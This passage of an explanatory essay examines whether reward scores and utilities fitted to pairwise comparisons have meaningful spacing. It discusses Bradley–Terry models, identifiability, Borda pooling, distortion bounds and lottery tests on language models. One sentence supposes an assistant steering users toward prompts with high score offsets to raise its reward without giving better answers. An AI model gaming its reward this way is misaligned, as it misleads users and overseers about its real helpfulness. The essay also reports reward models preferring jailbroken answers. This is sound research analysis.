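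Some recent methods learn the curve along with the scores. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) starts with the logistic curve, then alternates between fitting the scores and replacing the curve with the rising curve that best fits the results. This improved predictions and rankings in tests on simulated data and results from football, baseball and tennis. The method removes the need to choose between logistic and normal curves in advance, but still assumes that win rates depend only on differences between scores.

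That assumption can fail. It implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as a case where no scores could reproduce the results.

### Easy to tell apart, or worth a gamble?

Debreu's conditions can hold for a scale that has little to do with welfare. Suppose someone judges piles of gold coins by eye, with errors proportional to the size of the pile. They pick 20 coins over 10 as reliably as 2,000 over 1,000. Their win rates therefore produce a logarithmic scale like Fechner's, which measures how easy the piles are to tell apart. On this scale, doubling the small pile counts as much as doubling the large one, although one adds 10 coins and the other 1,000.

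Davidson and Marschak describe a starker case, in which people always prefer 6 cents to 5 cents and $5,000 to nothing. If equal probabilities mean equal gaps, an extra cent is worth as much as an extra $5,000. They call this "intuitively absurd" and avoid it by excluding pairs where people always choose the same option. They suggest that a better theory would apply the rule only to the remaining pairs, but they don't develop one.

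Davidson and Marschak need a further condition to connect the scale with gambles. Let G be a gamble with an even chance of a or b. They require P(a, G) = P(G, b), which places the gamble halfway between its prizes on the scale built from win rates. They prove that if the set of options is rich enough, this condition and the quadruple condition are together necessary and sufficient for the same scale to rank even-chance gambles by their average utility. Without the extra condition, u might be cardinal and still differ from vNM utility.

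An experimenter could test whether the two scales match. In the running example, B beats C more often than A beats B, so B lies more than halfway from C to A. If the scales match, the person should choose B for certain over an even chance of A or C more than half the time. The judge of coins could easily fail this test. On the logarithmic scale, 20 coins are halfway between 10 and 40, so if the scales match, the judge should be indifferent between 20 coins and an even chance of 10 or 40. But the gamble gives 25 coins on average, so someone who simply wants more coins would take it.

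Davidson and Marschak's own experiment was less direct. They had 17 Stanford students make 319 choices each, nearly all between even-chance gambles for small sums, and checked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They also inferred from the choices which of two gaps in utility was larger, and checked those rankings for cycles. Students choosing at random would have produced about 19 cycles in each set of 76 triples. The averages were 10.4 for gambles and 10.7 for gaps, close to what Davidson and Marschak expected if strong stochastic transitivity held. The students were clearly not choosing at random, but many theories predict few cycles. The experiment also excluded sure outcomes, so it could not show whether win rates between sure outcomes predict choices between gambles.

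In a pilot study, the students almost always repeated their earlier choice when they saw the same pair again. Davidson and Marschak suspected that the students remembered what they had chosen. Probabilities estimated from repeated choices would nearly all have been 0 or 1, so Davidson and Marschak showed each pair only once in the main experiment.

### When nobody disagrees

If A always beats B, each comparison between them adds log(1 + e^(−d)) to the Bradley–Terry loss, where d is A's score minus B's. This term keeps falling as d grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. Yamasaki notes that the scores of players who win or lose every match can go to plus or minus infinity.

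If people agree about every pair, any scores in the right order can fit the comparisons, because multiplying the scores by a large enough number brings the loss as close to zero as one likes. The comparisons then contain only a ranking, so the spacing has to come from some other part of the training.

One such part is regularisation, a penalty that keeps numbers from growing too large. Suppose the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and two in which B beats C, and the training loss includes 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores. The best-fitting scores put B 59% of the way from C to A. A penalty ten times as strong puts it at 76%. If the data contained each comparison once, B would be exactly halfway with either penalty. B's position therefore depends on how often each pair appeared and on a setting an engineer chose, neither of which has anything to do with welfare. Stopping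 training early has a similar effect, because the gaps would otherwise have kept growing.

The data used to train reward models usually contains very little repetition. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which isn't enough to calculate a win rate.

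The network gets around this by converting each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and giving similar scores to responses with similar embeddings. It can then learn a win rate from many comparisons between similar pairs. If annotators pick polite refusals over rude ones in 90% of such pairs, the network can learn a gap of about 2.2 between them, even though nobody judged any pair twice. The spacing therefore depends on both the annotators and which texts the network treats as similar.

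Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a suitable network recovers the true gaps between scores if the true scores vary smoothly with the embedding, the annotators' errors follow the logistic model and few comparisons are very one-sided. One-sided comparisons are a problem because the error in a gap is roughly the error in the win probability p divided by p(1 − p). Mistaking a 75% win rate for 75.5% changes the logistic gap by only 0.03, but mistaking 99% for 99.5% changes it by 0.70. The theorem assumes the logistic model, so it is not evidence that the recovered scores measure welfare.

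### A welfare score graded on order alone

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to teach language models about welfare, left the spacing of its scores unexamined. It introduced ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments about everyday scenarios. For the utilitarianism task, crowdworkers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical person from the United States. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers threw out sets with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs. The researchers then trained language models to give each scenario a single number, using a ranking method with the same logistic loss.

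The researchers graded this "utility function" by how often it put a pair in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the scores would have received the same grade. Hendrycks and colleagues say they did not train the models to predict numerical ratings, partly because utilities are defined only up to a positive affine transformation, for which they cite von Neumann and Morgenstern. This is a good reason to leave the zero and the unit free. But the workers ranked no lotteries, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not determine the spacing of the scores.

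Removing disagreement also removed most of the information that the logistic model uses to set distances. In one example, biting into a sour apple is more pleasant than biting into a laundry detergent pod. In another, learning on your birthday that you have cancer is more pleasant than learning it on your wedding day. The difference in welfare is presumably much larger in the first pair, where one option involves being poisoned, than in the second, where only the timing of terrible news differs. But both pairs passed the agreement filter, and in training each counts simply as a win for the more pleasant option.

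None of this is a problem for the dataset's main purpose, which was to measure what models know about ethics. It would become a problem if someone used the scores as a quantity to optimise, which is how the paper suggests a utility function could be used. Hendrycks and colleagues describe utilitarianism to computer scientists as maximising the expectation of the sum of everyone's utility functions, and an expectation depends on the distances between scores, which their test did not check.

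### Order consistency and its limits

Sun and colleagues argue that reward models don't need the right distances between scores. Their standard is order consistency, which means that the model gives the truly better of any two responses the higher score. This is enough if the system generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

The weaker standard allows simpler training. Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the other response, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. They tested this in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. When they used the scores to choose the best of 500 responses, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, which model each comparison as a difference between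 two scores. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The experiments support order consistency for choosing the best response, but they don't test the spacing. The spacing of a classifier's scores depends on which items the annotators compared. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model in the running example and compare all three pairs equally often. A classifier that learns each item's overall win rate will put B 79% of the way from C to A. If the annotators never compare A with B, it will put B at 90%. The order is right both times, but an agent choosing between B for certain and a gamble with a 0.85 chance of A and otherwise C would take the gamble with the first set of scores and refuse it with the second.

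*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to give scores an absolute meaning. It criticizes Bradley–Terry scores for being unbounded and for showing only which response is better, not whether either is good. Its model gives each response a probability of receiving each of a fixed set of ratings, and training makes the preferred response likely to get the higher rating. Optional labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" tie parts of the scale to levels of quality. The method improved accuracy by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models.

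Fixed ratings keep the scores bounded, but training on preferences still pushes winners towards the top of the scale and losers towards the bottom. This training also doesn't make the steps between ratings equal, because the preference loss depends only on which response gets the higher rating. Replacing ratings of 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 2 and 10 would not change the loss.

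## What do comparisons leave undetermined, even with unlimited data?

More comparisons reduce the sampling error in a learned score, but they may never determine its spacing. If everyone agrees that A is better than B and B is better than C, more comparisons add nothing after the first few, and we still don't know whether B is closer to A or to C. The spacing is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. An unidentified spacing does harm only if a decision depends on it.

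### A test for data sources

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. Let R be a reward function, which scores each thing an agent might do. Let f(R) be the data that R would produce, and g(R) whatever someone wants to compute from R, such as the best way for the agent to act. The data are good enough for that use if

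f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, all the reward functions that fit the data must lead to the same answer. A ranking of A, B and C passes this test for finding the best sure outcome. It fails for choosing between B and an even chance of A or C, where the original and squared scores disagree.

Skalse and colleagues apply the test to agents that act over many steps and earn a reward at each one. A sequence of steps is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps after the start multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A judge compares whole trajectories, or finite fragments of them, by their returns.

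| What the judge compares | What unlimited data determine |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with logistic noise of a known size | The reward of every step that can occur |
| Whole trajectories, with the same noise | Every return, up to one constant added to all of them |
| Fragments, without noise | Always the order of the rewards and which are zero; in some environments, also their ratios |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories, without noise | Every return, up to a zero and a unit |

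A noisy judge's choices reveal more about how far apart rewards are than a perfect judge's do. Suppose the judge compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, and picks the step with probability p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the step's reward is log(p/(1 − p))/β, where a larger β means less noise. A perfect judge would pick any step with a positive reward every time, whether that reward was 1 or 100. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal distances.

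### A scale from adding over time

Noiseless comparisons can sometimes fix ratios because returns are sums. In an example adapted from Skalse and colleagues, γ is 0.9 and an agent can repeat either of two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1.9. Taking the first action twice returns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the same as taking the second once, so the judge is indifferent. Squaring the rewards would break this tie, because taking the first action twice would still return 1.9 but taking the second once would return 3.61. Only multiplying both rewards by the same positive number preserves the tie. This works like the trade-offs in conjoint measurement, with moments in time in place of health and income.

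If an agent earns only a single reward, there are no sums to compare, so adding over time can't fix a scale. Even where it does, that scale need not determine how someone chooses between gambles. Someone could rank trajectories by their returns but choose between gambles by the expected square root of the return. This person would rank all trajectories exactly as a maximiser of expected return does, but would turn down some gambles that the maximiser takes. Skalse and colleagues exclude such cases from their result on lotteries by assuming that the return is the person's vNM utility. If the return is meant to measure lifetime welfare, that assumption is Bernoulli's hypothesis.

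### Two developers with identical labels

A similar problem arises for language models, with prompts in place of moments. Whitfill and Slocum give a very short proof that no method using only ordinal labels can always select the most preferred model.

Suppose only two models are feasible. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, Model 2 writes the better poem, and they behave identically otherwise. One developer prefers Model 1 because they care more about the medical answer, while another prefers Model 2 because they care more about the poem. The developers agree about which medical answer is better and which poem is better, so their labels match on every comparison, however many they label. A method that receives only these labels must select the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

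In the formal version of the proof, the two developers also agree about every gamble between answers to the same prompt. Using standard gambles on each prompt separately would therefore give every prompt its own vNM scale but leave the problem unsolved, because those gambles would not determine how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another.

The conflict disappears if a third feasible model gives both of the better answers. But real training seems to involve trade-offs. In a run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the loss rose on 27% of prompts while the overall loss fell.

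Their uniqueness theorem shows exactly how much freedom the scores have. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives that response. The developer ranks models by

Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y).

Another set of scores r′ produces the same ranking of all possible models exactly when

r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The constant b(x) can differ between prompts, but the unit a must be the same for all of them. The constants are harmless because every model must answer every prompt. The probabilities of its responses to a prompt sum to 1, so b(x) adds the same amount to every model's total. But tripling the scores on poetry prompts alone would make poetry three times as important relative to medicine without changing any comparison between two poems.

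This is convenient for reward models, since comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine b(x) anyway. The constants matter if the agent can influence which prompts it receives. An assistant that steered its users towards prompts with high constants would raise its average score without giving anyone a better answer.

### Can noise supply the common unit?

The proof assumes that a developer labels the same pair the same way every time. Real judges don't, so one could argue that repeated labels show how much better one answer is, as well as which is better. Suppose the better medical answer wins 95% of its comparisons and the better poem wins 73%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gaps are 2.9 and 1.0, so the medical improvement counts for almost three times as much. With enough repeats, the results of Skalse and colleagues on noisy comparisons apply, which removes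 the theorem's obstacle.

This reply works only if the logistic curve is right and every pair receives many independent judgments, or at least resembles other pairs that do. It also assumes that the noise is the same size on every prompt, which is its least plausible assumption. Suppose the noise is three times as large for medical answers as for poems. Then an improvement to a medical answer that is worth three times as much as an improvement to a poem wins just as often, and both receive the same score gap. Even unlimited data would not reveal the error, because nobody compares medical answers with poems.

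### A mild majority against an intense minority

Whitfill and Slocum try to satisfy only the developer's preference. Most datasets pool labels from many judges, so the units of each judge's preferences matter in the same way as the units for each prompt. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the judge's identity.

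In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. To put numbers on this, suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of welfare when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it changes average welfare by

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2.

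If everyone reliably picks the answer that is better for them, 80% of the labels favor leaving out the grant, so mentioning it gets a Bradley–Terry score log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 lower than leaving it out. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of that 80% more precise.

Some inconsistency in each student's choices helps the comparisons reflect the size of gains and losses, but not enough for the grant to win here. If every student follows a personal Bradley–Terry model with these gaps, the high-income students vote against the grant 73% of the time and the low-income students almost always vote for it, so the grant still loses 58% of the comparisons. The logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps, so a student who gains 10 votes for the grant only slightly more often than one who gains 5.

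### Pooled scores and the Borda count

With more than two options, the pooled scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data produces this ranking if judges compare all pairs equally often.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof and trace its main step back to Zermelo. At the best-fitting scores, no small change to the score of any option y can reduce the loss. This requires that

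average over z of F(s(y) − s(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z),

where F is the logistic curve, z runs over all the options, and y against itself counts as ½. The right side gives y's Borda count. The left side rises with s(y), so an option with a higher count must have a higher score.

The rule can get even the order of average welfare wrong. Suppose there are two kinds of judge, who always pick the option that is better for them:

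| | Welfare for 55% of judges | Welfare for 45% of judges | Average welfare | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5.50 | 55% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.45 | 72.5% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 22.5% |

A is the best option on average, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B wins every comparison with C, which raises its total wins, and the fitted scores put B about 0.53 above A. Without the comparisons involving C, A would have scored highest. So the ranking of A and B depends on which other options are in the data. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity especially troubling for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer.

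Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count is an average of percentiles, where each percentile is the option's position among all the options ranked by one judge's welfare. If a judge's welfare levels follow a bell curve, moving from one standard deviation above the mean to two adds about 14 percentile points, while moving from two to three adds only about 2. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in an average of welfare. This may sometimes be desirable, since giving people with extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. These are possible reasons to use the rule, even though its scores are not average welfare.

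The pooled order matches the order of average welfare if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every option. The grant example violates this condition because views about the grant vary much more than views about the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average welfare from pooled labels.

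They also tested a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the jailbroken answer higher on 4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 52% for one trained on the helpfulness labels and 25% for one trained on both. Most ways of pooling the labels would give a figure in between, so this isn't specific evidence for the Borda result. But the figure was only 13% for a model that estimated a spread of possible scores for each answer and then judged answers by the bottom of that spread. The spread kept useful information about the disagreement between raters that a single score loses.

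### How much average welfare can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion. This is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually achieves, in the worst case over all populations. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows an individual Bradley–Terry model, so an option that is better by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). If each person makes only one comparison, then with many options no method can guarantee a distortion below

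(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many people take part. Choosing the option with the highest Bradley–Terry score guarantees at most the square of this number.

| β | How often people pick an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

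The limit comes from a population whose comparisons don't show which option is best. Suppose β is 5. About 20% of people get a utility of 1 from option A and 0 from every other option, while the other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other option. A's average utility is 0.20 and every other option's is 0.08, but every pair of options splits evenly because a few strong preferences for A balance many weak preferences against it. A method can therefore find A only by luck, and with many options it will nearly always miss. As the majority's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards zero, with the group sizes adjusted to keep every pair even, the ratio of A's average utility to that of any other option approaches 2.53.

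Pooled win rates track average utility most closely when judges are erratic (low β). The curve is then almost straight over the relevant range, so a preference twice as strong moves the win rate about twice as far from 50%. As β rises, people's choices come closer to a plain ranking, and information about how strong their preferences are is lost.

Nash learning, which works from win rates without fitting a score, achieves the best possible guarantee, even when training must also keep the model close to a reference model. Under the same constraint, the distortion of standard reward modelling can grow exponentially with β. In a divided population, no single set of scores fits all the win rates. The fit can be worst for options that are rarely compared, and those may be the only options the model can reach.

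These are worst cases, and they don't show how much welfare ordinary training loses. The size of a distortion depends on where zero utility is set, since adding the same positive constant to every utility brings the ratio closer to 1. The shared β also implicitly sets a unit for comparing people, so if some people judge more carefully than others, the model will treat them as having more at stake.

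### Repeated questions and known groups

Asking each person about the same pair again can recover some of the lost intensity. Suppose that in one population everyone picks A over B half the time. In another, 80% of people pick A 60% of the time and 20% pick it 10% of the time. A wins half of all comparisons in both. But under the Bradley–Terry model, A's average advantage in the second population is

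0.8 × 0.405 − 0.2 × 2.197 ≈ −0.115,

so B is better on average. A second answer from each person separates the two populations: 25% of people pick A twice in the first, and 29% in the second.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) derives the number of repeats needed to rank language models by average utility. The number grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models, and no method can improve on that rate. Halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats for each person and task. This is encouraging, but the result assumes that everyone has the same known β and that each person's repeated answers are independent. Davidson and Marschak's students almost always repeated their first answer, probably from memory, and an answer repeated from memory adds no information. Existing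 data also contain few repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite a public dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three votes each on average.

Another approach needs only one comparison per person but also uses information about which groups that person belongs to. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let a model give different answers to users in different groups. Given enough data, their algorithm matches the best possible guarantee of Gölz and colleagues simultaneously for every group specified in advance, even if the groups overlap. When almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the Pell Grant example, a chatbot that knew which users had low incomes could give the grant information only to them, without anyone measuring how much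 either group cared. If group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the earlier limit still applies.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning. To calculate those figures, they had to treat the coffee ratings as a cardinal measure of welfare.

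## Do utilities fitted to language models' choices predict their choices between gambles?

Davidson and Marschak could not ask their students the same question repeatedly without the risk that the students would remember their earlier answers. Researchers can ask a language model the same question twenty times in separate conversations, with no memory carried between them, and estimate how often it prefers one outcome to another. They can then fit a scale to those frequencies and test whether it predicts the model's choices between gambles.

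The test treats a lottery as one more item to compare. Suppose a model's choices between sure outcomes give A, B and C fitted utilities of 10, 6 and 0. The researchers then ask it to choose between various sure outcomes and an even chance of A or C, and fit a utility to the lottery from its answers. If the model maximises expected utility and the scale has the right spacing, the lottery's fitted utility will be 5, halfway between A and C. If it is 3, either the spacing is wrong or the model does not follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. More choices between sure outcomes could not reveal this, because squaring the utilities would leave the favourite in every pair unchanged.

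### The lottery test

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues ran this test in *Utility Engineering* on 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt gave a model two outcomes and required it to answer "A" or "B". The model answered ten times with the outcomes in each order, because models sometimes favour one letter regardless of which outcome it labels.

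An algorithm picked about 9,000 of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs of outcomes, favoring pairs with similar fitted utilities. This helps in estimating the gaps between utilities, because large gaps are then mostly sums of small ones, and for small gaps it matters little whether the assumed curve is normal or logistic. The researchers also used a version of the Thurstone model that gives each outcome its own amount of noise, so an outcome that is hard to judge need not distort the gaps around it.

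The answers themselves were less helpful. On average, OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured one outcome over the other by 90% to 10%. When it had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Such answers average to a 50% win rate across the two orders, and the researchers argue that the models were expressing indifference. If so, many of the win rates record either a firm preference or a tie, and neither shows much about how much more a model values one outcome than the other.

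*Utility Engineering* reports that the fitted utilities correctly predicted GPT-4o's favourite in 92.0% of new pairs, compared with 50.3% when the same method was applied to random answers. This shows that the model has a fairly consistent ranking, but it doesn't test the spacing between the utilities. The utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. That rules out some accidents of wording, but it doesn't show that the spacing is right, because a distorted scale could be equally stable.

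The lotteries do test the spacing. Some gave explicit probabilities, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. For each model, the researchers averaged the absolute difference between a lottery's fitted utility and the expected utility of its prizes. More capable models had smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.87 between the error and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The paper plots the errors on an axis from 0.3 to 1.0, so even the best models seem to have an average error of roughly 0.3.

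Other lotteries left the probabilities unstated. For example, a Democrat winning the 2028 American presidential election should be worth the average value of victories by the possible Democratic candidates, weighted by how likely each victory is. The correlation with MMLU was weaker for these lotteries, at −0.68. They are closer to the risks an agent faces in practice, but they test the spacing of utilities less cleanly, because an error in the model's probabilities can make an error in the spacing harder to detect or be mistaken for one.

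### How a curved scale could pass

The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so an error of 0.3 is 5% of the range. But most choices involve outcomes whose utilities differ by much less than the full range. In one of the paper's illustrations, five outcomes, including a coffee mug, $5,000 and the discovery of a new fundamental particle, have utilities from −0.76 to 0.92, and two of the four gaps between neighbouring outcomes are smaller than 0.3.

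A simple baseline is to ignore the prizes and place every lottery at 0. If the utilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every lottery is an even chance of two randomly chosen outcomes, this baseline is wrong by 0.56 on average. The best models' errors are roughly half that, which is an improvement but not a precise match. Some of the remaining error may come from the limited number of comparisons used to place each lottery.

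A badly curved scale could do equally well on this measure. Suppose a model's choices between lotteries follow a utility u, with outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the fitted scale is

s = 6u² − 3,

which runs from −3 to 3. For an even chance of two outcomes with utilities u₁ and u₂, the average of the fitted scores exceeds the lottery's own fitted score by

1.5 × (u₁ − u₂)².

Over randomly chosen pairs, this error averages 0.25, slightly less than the smallest errors on the plot. But the same squaring reversed the choice between B and a gamble on A or C. A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and get fitted scores of 3, −0.84 and −3. The model's own choices would place an even chance of A or C at −1.5, so it prefers B. An agent averaging the fitted scores would value that lottery at 0 and choose it over B. The error for that lottery is 1.5, six times the average.

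So the average error can be small even if the errors are large on the gambles that matter most, those between very good and very bad outcomes. Lotteries over similar prizes give almost no evidence about whether the scores are cardinal, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. In the formula above, prizes 0.2 apart produce an error of only 0.06.

The sign of the errors would be more informative than their average size, because curvature of this kind pushes the utilities of all lotteries in the same direction, and by more as the prizes get further apart, while random noise makes some too high and others too low. Averaging absolute errors removes that pattern. *Utility Engineering* therefore gives good evidence that more capable models come closer to maximising expected utility on their fitted scale, but much weaker evidence that the scale has the right shape. The models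 it tested date from 2024 or earlier, and if the trend has continued, current models should have smaller errors.

### Fitting risk attitudes directly

A researcher can also fit a utility curve directly to choices between gambles. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, did this with six small models of seven or eight billion parameters. A typical question asked the model to choose between a gamble with an even chance of $100 or $200 and one with a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. They fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's answers and checked how well the best one predicted new choices. They also gave the models a 13-item questionnaire on financial risk, where a higher score means more willingness to take risks, and varied the tone of the prompt.

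| Model | New choices predicted by the best fit | Questionnaire score: neutral prompt | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94% | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83% | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 74% | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60% | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 |

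The curves fit the two models trained to follow instructions ("Instruct") best. For the distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, even the best curve predicted only 60% of choices, while guessing would get about half right. Wang and colleagues warn that earlier studies often interpreted a fitted curve without checking whether it described the model's behaviour. Researchers can always fit a curve and call it cautious or bold, but a curve that predicts choices this badly gives little information about the distances between outcomes.

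Epstein–Zin utility performed best for three of the six models, including the one with the best fit. This formula evaluates a lottery's prizes together and does not give each prize a separate utility, so it can predict a model's choices between gambles very well without supplying numbers for an agent to average.

On the questionnaire, all six models scored as having average risk tolerance under a neutral prompt, although their fitted utility functions differed. The instruction-trained models also changed the most when the prompt encouraged caution or boldness. If a sentence in the prompt can change how much risk a model accepts, utilities built from its gambles may be spaced differently for each prompt. An analyst could study the model under one standard prompt, but would have to justify using those utilities in other settings. These are small models, and larger ones may change less with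 the prompt.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed numbers in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates, such as the finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. These rates depend much less on the distances between utilities than they appear to.

To calculate them, the researchers asked about different numbers of lives from each country and fitted the curve

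U(N) = a·ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives and a and b can differ between countries. They then found the numbers at which two countries' curves have the same height. If one Japanese life and ten American lives have the same utility, they still have the same utility after someone squares or cubes every positive score. An exchange rate describes indifference between two sure outcomes, so a ranking is enough to determine it.

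Spacing comes in when the researchers have to fill in numbers of lives that the model did not compare, or average over noisy answers. The result can be sensitive because the formula converts differences in height into ratios of lives. If both countries have the same a, the exchange rate is

exp((b₁ − b₂)/a).

When a is 0.3, raising one curve by 0.2 nearly doubles the rate. A more basic uncertainty is how the models interpreted the question. They chose which of two "states of the world" they preferred, and preferring the news that some people were saved is not quite the same as deciding whom to save.

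Gambles over lives, however, depend on the spacing between utilities. On the logarithmic curve, saving 100 people for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of saving 1 or 10,000. Taking exponentials can make utility proportional to the number of lives instead. This preserves every comparison between sure outcomes within a country, and it preserves the exchange rates if a is the same for every country. But the gamble, which saves 5,000.5 people on average, becomes about fifty times as good as saving 100 for certain.

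The logarithm fits GPT-4o's utilities closely, but possibly for the same reason as in the example of the judge of coins. The model may distinguish 10 lives from 20 as easily as 1,000 from 2,000, even if it values every life equally. Asking it to choose between 100 lives for certain and the gamble would help separate these explanations.

### Comparing experiences and finding a zero

Ren and colleagues used a similar procedure, which Williams describes, to produce welfare scores for language models. They generated conversations of more than 300 kinds and inserted two at a time into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them. They asked the model which of the two experiences had made it "more happy / less sad". They tested 56 models this way, across text, images and audio.

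Such questions can't be used for the lottery test because they present both experiences as having already happened, and one can't gamble on which of them took place. A test of the spacing would have to use questions about future experiences.

The Center for AI Safety puts the zero point, which separates good experiences from bad ones, between legal and compliance tasks (+0.13) and handling nonsensical input (−0.04). A ranking alone cannot determine this point, because adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well.

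One general way to find a zero point is to compare bundles. A researcher asks a model to choose between experience x alone and x together with y. Experience y is good if the model prefers the bundle and bad if it prefers x alone. Repeating this for many experiences places the zero point between the worst one that improves a bundle and the best one that makes it worse.

The researcher can be more precise by fitting the bundles on the same scale as the single experiences. If values add up when measured from the zero z, then

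s(x and y) − z = [s(x) − z] + [s(y) − z], so z = s(x) + s(y) − s(x and y).

If values add up, and x scores 2, y scores 1 and the bundle of both scores 2.5, then the zero is at 0.5. Other pairs should give the same zero. If they don't, perhaps because a second pleasant conversation adds less than the first, then values don't simply add up. Ren and colleagues also had models compare bundles, and Williams reports that the results suggested cardinal structure. That would be evidence about the spacing between scores that doesn't come from gambles. But a scale on which bundles add up may not predict choices under risk, just as a scale built from trade-offs in conjoint measurement may not.

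The position of the zero matters when options can differ in their number of experiences. Five sessions of formatting data at +0.50 each total 2.50, and two sessions of creative work at +1.32 each total 2.64, so an agent that sums the scores would choose the creative work. Moving the zero down by 0.05 would add 0.05 to each session's score. The totals would become 2.75 and 2.74, and the agent would choose formatting data.

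But a zero doesn't determine the distances between scores. Cubing every score preserves the scores' signs and order, but positive personal reflection goes from 2.30 to 12.17, coding from 0.70 to 0.34 and a user in crisis from −1.34 to −2.41. The even chance of reflection or a crisis, which averaged less than coding on the original scores, now averages 4.88, far more than coding.

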